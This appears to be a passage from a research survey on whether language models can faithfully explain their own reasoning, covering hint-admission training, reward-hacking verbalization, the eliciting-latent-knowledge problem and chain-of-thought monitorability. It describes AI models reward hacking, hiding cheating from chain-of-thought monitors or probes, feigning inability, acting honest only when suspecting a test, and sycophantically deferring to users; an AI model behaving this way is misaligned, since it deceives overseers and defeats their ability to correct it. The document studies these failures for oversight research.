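The threshold of 0.7 is probably specific to that one experiment, which used a learning rate five times higher than usual because false explanations did little damage at the usual rate. In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3 8B on explanations that were true of Llama 3.1 8B, which matched Qwen's own in only 53% of cases. Qwen still explained its own behaviour better than Llama's, although its accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

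### Training models to admit what swayed them

Both of these studies ask the model a separate question about an answer. A user is more likely to read the chain of thought, so other researchers train that directly. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, give a model questions with hints and have a second model read its chain of thought and predict what the answer would be without the hint. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its chain of thought to state the hint's influence, up to ten times or until the prediction is right. The researchers then train the first model towards the successful chains and away from the misleading ones.

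On one task, the second model caught 87% of hint-driven answers after this training, up from 12%, with false alarms below 3%. In a typical example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last doughnut and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model called the act minor and answered no. After training, it argues that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, then writes "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and still answers no.

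The new text correctly states that the user's opinion decided the answer, but it may still misdescribe how the model reached that answer. The rewriting taught the model to write its own verdict first and then defer to the user, whether or not its computation follows that order.

Rewriting also reached a given level in two hours, while plain reinforcement learning using the same score took more than ten. Rewriting worked better on new hints too. Telling the model exactly how its reasoning would be tested helped, but much less than training did.

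Admissions matter most when a model learns to exploit a flaw in its reward. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on chains of thought that another model had edited to admit the influence of two kinds of hint. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers whenever a hint pointed to them. They measured:

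undetected share = (1 − admission rate) × share of answers that follow the hint

After reinforcement learning, all versions of the model followed the hints almost every time. The table shows the results for five kinds of hint that were not in the edited chains.

| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Undetected before | Undetected after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 88% |
| Training to ignore hints | 2.5% | 99% |
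| Training to admit hints | 6% | 6% |

Training the model to ignore hints looked better at first than training it to admit using them, but reinforcement learning undid the effect, and the model had also learned not to mention hints. When the model was trained to admit using hints, its admission rate rose from 43% to 94% during reinforcement learning. The reward didn't favour admissions, so the model probably kept making them because they were already part of how it reached the rewarded answers.

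By the end of training, though, the admissions contained little information. Early ones often named the answer the model would otherwise have favoured, while later ones were more like "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C." The model also admitted to using a hint almost every time it saw one. This was accurate when hints decided nearly every answer, but the same habit would produce false confessions where hints had less influence. Turpin and colleagues add that teaching a model to discuss exploits might lead it to find complicated ones it would otherwise have missed.

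OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar and colleagues, December 2025) describes training a model to write a separate report, after its answer, on whether it followed its instructions. The reward for the report depends only on its honesty, so admitting a violation doesn't reduce the reward for the answer. Someone still has to judge whether the report is honest, which is much easier for a shortcut that is visible in the transcript than for a motive.

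Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, turn the word-insertion test of faithfulness into a reward, and also apply it to inserted users' opinions. After explaining its answer, the model earns:

reward = 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion exactly when it changed the answer, and 0 otherwise

A model can't do well by mentioning every insertion, because half of them make no difference.

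The study also shows that a model can learn to detect an influence without learning to disclose it. With ordinary supervised training, Llama 3.1 8B learned to say yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed its answer, and these replies correlated with the truth at 0.537. But when it explained its answers, it often wrote that the word had no effect. Rewarding the explanations brought the correlation between mentions and actual influence to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen3 8B. When the influence was a user's opinion, the paper gives the same figures for both kinds of training, 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen. Identical results to three decimals look like a reporting error, so the figures for inserted words are safer to rely on.

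Cheah and colleagues point out another weakness. They determined which insertions mattered before training and never updated these labels, so the explanations may have become more accurate partly because the models' answers shifted to fit the labels. Guo and colleagues' penalty is designed to limit such shifts.

### Does the training transfer to new tasks?

Planted hints are convenient for training because researchers know what to look for, but users need explanations when nobody knows what to look for. *Would this change your answer?* uses CHIVE, an automated investigator that reads a model's responses to thousands of ordinary user prompts and picks out surprising responses. CHIVE then repeatedly edits each of those prompts until it finds what causes the behaviour. The researchers used these results to train Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to predict whether a given edit would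 change their own behaviour.

Both models also became much better at predicting whether a hint had changed their answer, although the training hadn't targeted hints. According to the paper, this is the first known case of such training carrying over to an entirely new setting. The table compares this training with the other methods.

| Method | What the model learns to do | Where it carried over | Where it didn't, or hardly did |
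|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Potts | Write reasoning that lets an observer predict its answer without the hint | New hints and other sets of questions | Related questions without hints; hints against an answer |
| Turpin and colleagues | Admit the influence of hints | Five new kinds of hint | Untested beyond fairly similar hints |
| Cheah and colleagues | Mention an insertion only if it changed the answer | Other sets of questions | Between inserted words and users' opinions |
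| Guo and colleagues | Predict its answer without a hint or instruction | Nonsense questions in the same format; behaviour learned at the same time | Untested between tasks |
| *Would this change your answer?* | Predict the effects of edits to ordinary prompts | Planted hints | Explanations in the model's own words |

Hase and Potts's results show that the learning can be narrow. Their method improved scores by about 35 points for hints, but by only 2 points when the second model had to predict answers to related questions, such as one asking for the least of something instead of the most. Training on one kind of question didn't help with the other. Qwen3 235B's score rose from 34 to 72 for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53 to 57 for hints against one, such as a code comment marking an option as incorrect. The hints against an answer changed the model's answers nearly as often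 as the hints in favour did.

CHIVE's broader training data seems to help, but predicting the effect of an edit is of little use by itself, since anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see the result. An explanation in the model's own words would be more useful because it could point to a cause nobody had thought to test. The researchers also trained models to give such explanations, but on hints only the larger model improved notably, from 0.59 to 0.68.

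The predictions also gave no sign of privileged access. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. Li and colleagues had compared the same two models on hints and found a large advantage for Qwen, and nobody has yet explained the difference. If CHIVE's result is typical, this training mostly teaches a model how models like it tend to behave. That could make its explanations more accurate, but a user could get equally good ones from another model.

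### Accounts of plans over many steps

None of these studies trained a model to faithfully explain a multi-step plan. Most concern a single answer to a question, and the agent in the simulated house reported where ducks were, not what it was going to do.

Developers could also ask a model how removing part of the input would change its plan. For example, they could ask the coding agent, "If you couldn't see the test, would you still correct the leap-year rule?" They could then run it without the test and train it to give the answer that matches what it did. This would also help the agent describe its goals accurately, since an agent trying to fix the code should behave differently without the test than one trying to pass it.

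The main obstacle is the number of agent runs needed. Guo and colleagues trained on about 12,600 exam questions, and each label required only two short answers. An agent would have to do a whole task with and without the test, several times each, because its runs vary. At ten runs per version, the same number of labels would take about 250,000 runs. A model may need fewer examples to learn about itself, as Li and colleagues found for features, but nobody has shown this for plans. The agent's behaviour must also differ between the two versions in enough cases. Guo and colleagues warn that if an edit almost never changes what a model does, the model can learn to write "no change" every time.

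Developers could also train agents to follow the plans they write. Roy and colleagues' resets suggest a way to do this. When Mehta and Datta shortened an agent's history but kept its plan, the plan didn't help, perhaps because the agent's training had never required it to rely on one. Developers could shorten the history at random during training and have the agent keep an up-to-date note of its plan and progress, so that it could finish the task only by using the note. A user could then read the note and edit it to change what the agent does next. But the agent would only have to record what it needs to continue, which may not include its reasons. For example, it can carry out "add an exception for 29 February 2028" without having recorded why.

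The weak results on hints against an answer are a bad sign for explanations of plans, because plans include many decisions not to do something. An agent may leave a file alone because a comment warns against editing it, or skip a test because an earlier one failed. If training improves only the reporting of reasons for doing something, a user could get an accurate explanation of the agent's edits and still not learn why it avoided the proper repair.

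## Could a model pass these tests without being faithful?

Developers who train a model to explain itself need a way to score its explanations, and the model could learn to score well without describing its computation. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a general form of this problem, which is how to train a model to report what it knows when people can't check its answers.

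### The diamond and the camera

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the *predictor*, takes a camera feed and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out actions whose predicted videos look good to people. Many of these actions are too complicated for anyone to follow, so one of them might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look good.

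To predict that video correctly, the predictor probably had to represent the theft. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do well:

- The *direct translator* finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words.
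- The *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe, and gives that as its answer.

The table shows how each would answer the question about the diamond.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a crude drawing | A crude drawing | No | No |
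| A thief takes it behind a perfect image | The diamond | No | Yes |

The reporters disagree only about the perfect image, which people can't label correctly because it looks just like a safe diamond. Both reporters would still have perfect scores after ten thousand more examples of the other kinds. Mistakes in the labels can favor the simulator. If people mislabel 2 examples in every 100 in a predictable way, the simulator can still score 100%, while the translator scores 98% because its correct answers on those 2 don't match the labels.

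### Attempts to separate the two

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get more informative labels. One person could plan a trick and label the result, while another only watches. A reporter that imitates the watcher would then lose points, but it could avoid this by imitating a more careful watcher who checks for every trick a person could think of. AI assistants could help people understand more, so the reporter would have to imitate a better-informed person. Such a reporter would still fail to report tampering that relied on something no person or assistant had understood.

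Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising complexity, which might favour the translator because the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But translation also gets more complicated as the predictor's concepts become less like ours. For example, if the predictor represents the room as atoms, the translator needs an elaborate rule just to count the people in it. Another idea is to compare answers across similar situations, since it is suspicious if the reporter mentions tampering only where a person could see it. But a reporter could learn to keep its false answers consistent, although Christiano and colleagues call their argument for this far from watertight.

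The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a later proposal that uses pairs of situations that produce the same video. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other it has been stolen. The simulator has to give the same answer to both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers depend on what really happened. This would rule out the simplest simulator, but a reporter's answer can depend on whether the diamond was stolen and still be wrong.

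Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove theorems about this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They give the example of a model trained on an engineer's labels to assess whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the model may learn to predict what the engineer would say, and it will then approve code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. They prove that if the judge (the engineer in this example) makes mistakes in training that a model can learn to predict, every fully capable model will imitate the judge. If the judge makes no mistakes in training but would make some outside it, training may produce either an honest model or an imitator.

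The second theorem assumes that training is unbiased among models that perform equally well. Real training is biased, for example toward simpler solutions, so the theorem doesn't show that imitation is likely. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, because translating information already in the predictor may be the most natural way to answer. They want a method that works even if this is false, and Christiano put the chance that one exists at perhaps 50%.

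*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model with judges of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it to answer as if an ideal judge were evaluating it. This relies on the model correctly extending the pattern to a judge it never had in training.

### What a pleasing account could get away with

Christiano and colleagues chose the diamond partly because its location is a plain fact about the world, and they avoided questions about what an AI is "trying" to do. Explaining a plan requires answering such questions, and researchers may disagree about which answers are correct. Where developers get their labels determines how far a merely pleasing explanation can depart from the truth.

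If a judge grades the model's account, the account only has to fit what the judge can see. Suppose the coding agent corrects the leap-year rule and writes that it wanted to repair the bug. A judge who reads the transcript will believe this, even if the agent was only trying to get the test to pass. A better judge could run the code and catch false claims about what the code does, but would still have no evidence about the agent's goal. OpenAI's training for confessions has the same limit. Replacing a human judge with a model doesn't remove the problem, because Friedl and colleagues' theorems cover any judge that can be wrong.

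If the labels come from the model's *measured behaviour*, the account has to predict what the model does. A false account of the goal can still pass if the true goal would lead to the same behaviour in every case the researchers try. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, cite the example of a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, always at the right-hand end of the level, and learned to run to the right. The false account "It is looking for the coin" would have predicted the agent's behaviour perfectly as long as the coin stayed there.

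An explanation can also help predict a model's behaviour without being specific to that model. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations from other models gave most of the predictive benefit of a model's own explanations, so a model could do quite well by giving an explanation that other models would also give. Labels based on a model's behaviour can also go out of date. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, the training changed that behaviour, so a model's predictions could describe how it behaved before training.

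If the labels come from interventions on activations, a model's explanation counts as correct only if it matches what happens when researchers change the computation. A model can still get some answers right without using any information about its own computation. Li gives the example of asking which words matter most in "Paris is the capital of". "Paris" and "capital" obviously matter more than "the", so the text alone is enough to answer correctly. Researchers therefore have to choose cases where the obvious answer is often wrong.

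An intervention can also show what influenced a model's action without showing the model's goal. Suppose researchers remove the coding agent's representation of the failing test, and its edit changes. This would show that the test influenced the edit, but not whether the agent was trying to repair the function or only to pass the test. The agent could have used the test to find the bug in either case, so "the test showed me where the problem was" would be a believable explanation for both. To distinguish the goals, researchers would need to see what the agent does when passing the test and repairing the function require different edits.

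### Inability and unwillingness

A model may give a false account because it can't give a true one, or because something leads it to withhold what it could report. Most experiments in this field test ability. Claude 3.5 Haiku had no apparent reason to mislead anyone about carrying a 1, and the models that failed to describe Ryd's table lookup gained nothing by leaving out the subtraction. Better training might fix these failures of ability. But a cooperative model's passing a test is only weak evidence of what a model with a motive to mislead would write.

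A model can be unwilling to report its behaviour accurately without scheming, because training can teach it to deny certain things whenever a question touches on them. Blandfort and Pawar's experiments with PropensityBench, a benchmark of harmful tendencies, suggest something like this. When they described a situation and asked models how often they would behave harmfully in it, the models denied it almost every time, and their answers did not correlate with their behaviour. The correlation was 0.26 when the researchers asked the same question about AI agents in general, and 0.21 when they asked the models which of two situations was more likely to lead them to behave that way.

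The models evidently had relevant information that the direct question didn't bring out, but it may have been about AI systems in general rather than about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar also tried a survey technique that lets people admit to embarrassing things by saying how many statements on a list are true of them, without saying which. The technique didn't improve the models' answers, which counts against deliberate concealment, but Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their experiments can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

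A false claim of ignorance is especially hard to expose. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that testing can refute a model's false claim that it can tell two things apart, but not its false claim that it can't. For example, if a model claims to recognise insecure code but can't tell it from secure code, it will give the same answer for both and get one wrong. If the model can tell them apart but denies it, it can answer exactly as a weaker model would. The proof assumes that this imitation is perfect. A real model might imitate the weaker one imperfectly, but researchers would then know only that the two differ, not that the model was hiding something.

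Looking inside a model can help with this problem, because a model may have an internal state that its answers don't reveal. Gemma detected many more injected concepts after Macar and colleagues removed its refusal direction. This result can be explained without assuming that Gemma was hiding anything, and the experiment doesn't show whether the same intervention would work on a model that was.

A model with a motive to mislead could also give honest accounts whenever it suspected a test. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes seemed to represent such a suspicion internally without mentioning it. Good results on a test that the model recognises are therefore weak evidence that its accounts are honest elsewhere.

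### When developers reward the measure

If developers penalise a model whenever its chain of thought mentions cheating, the model might stop cheating, or it might keep cheating and stop writing about it. Both would avoid the penalty, but in the second case the developers would lose the evidence that had let them detect the cheating.

In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026), OpenAI gives this reason for its policy of keeping chains of thought out of the reward, and notes that its earlier experiments had shown such concealment can happen. The paper also reports that OpenAI accidentally broke the policy while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear sign that these models' reasoning had become less informative, but it can't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

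Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that its accidental grading of chains of thought would otherwise have caused. Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A company's policy against rewarding reassuring reasoning therefore doesn't prove that it hasn't done so.

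Rewarding a model based on its activations carries the same risk. If developers reward a model whenever a probe finds no sign of deception, the model may stop deceiving people, or it may learn to represent deception in a form the probe doesn't detect. Natural language autoencoders could become unreliable in the same way if developers rewarded the model whenever the descriptions of its activations were reassuring.

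Some people therefore want to keep certain measures out of training. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) that developers should train a model on its outputs, but never on whatever they use to find out how it produced them. Many interpretability researchers similarly want to use their tools only to check finished models.

Others think an absolute ban would be premature. All training rewards some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and researchers can test how much it damages a particular measure. For instance, training against a fixed probe might leave other probes usable, while repeatedly retraining the probe might produce a model that is hard to read by any similar method. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also allows that rewarding good reasoning steps could be the right approach, even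 if it makes chains of thought less useful for monitoring.

Training can restore information to a model's reasoning as well as remove it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a customer-support model that had learned to deny product defects and to reveal less about this in its reasoning. After further training with a different objective, the model disclosed more defects, and a monitor reading its reasoning caught a larger share of the remaining deception.

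Rewarding a model for reassuring explanations is much more dangerous than rewarding it for correct ones, because a model rewarded for reassurance always does better by hiding what it has done wrong. Hase and Potts based their reward on whether an observer could predict the model's answer, so admitting a hint's influence could earn a higher reward than denying it. But even a reward for correctness can produce uninformative explanations. For example, the model that Turpin and colleagues trained came to admit using a hint almost every time it saw one.

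### Making imitation harder

Predicting the label is nearly the same task as telling the truth when the label comes from an intervention, but not when it comes from a human judge. Suppose researchers ask a model what it would output if they replaced some of its activations, and then replace them. The correct answer is whatever the model then outputs, so an explanation gains nothing by sounding good. Guessing doesn't work well either, as Li and colleagues found with a model they hadn't yet trained to explain itself.

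This reply is strongest for questions about the intervention itself. When researchers use the result as evidence about the model's ordinary reasoning, their method can be wrong in predictable ways, and training would then favour explanations that reproduce those errors. Friedl and colleagues leave feedback from interpretability tools to future work, but their first theorem would apply to a tool whose errors a model can learn, as it does to a person.

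Interventions can also reveal a difference between models that behave alike. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* compares a version of a model that reports its weights accurately with one that doesn't. When the researchers switched off the layers of each version's adapter one after another, the accurate version responded five to six layers earlier. A model trained only to score well with a judge might not show this earlier response, but nobody has tested that.

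Researchers can also keep some tests out of training, using ones in which a pleasing answer differs from a true one. The test that Plunkett and colleagues ran with random weights is one example, though Singh and colleagues note that it concerns a model's stable traits, not the computation behind a single answer. For the coding agent, researchers could hold back tasks where the test contains a mistake, so that repairing the function makes the test fail. The agent's account of its goal should then predict whether it follows the test or the specification. Such tasks remain useful only while developers keep them separate from training, and repeatedly retraining the model until it passes in effect makes them part of training.

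Comparing independent sources of evidence is a further safeguard. Mahran proves that if an evaluator checks the sources against each other, a model that controls one of them can mislead the evaluator only about distinctions that all the others miss. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give a practical example, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian. Descriptions of the model's activations suggested it had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. One message mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but whose replies were still in the original language.

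The training data was especially good evidence because the model could not have influenced it. Other sources are less independent than they look. A coding agent writes both its account and its edits, so it could mislead its users by making the two agree. The network that describes its activations may begin as a copy of the agent and could share some of its mistakes. Christiano and colleagues similarly recommend installing many sensors in the vault but don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough system might find a plan that fools every sensor at once.
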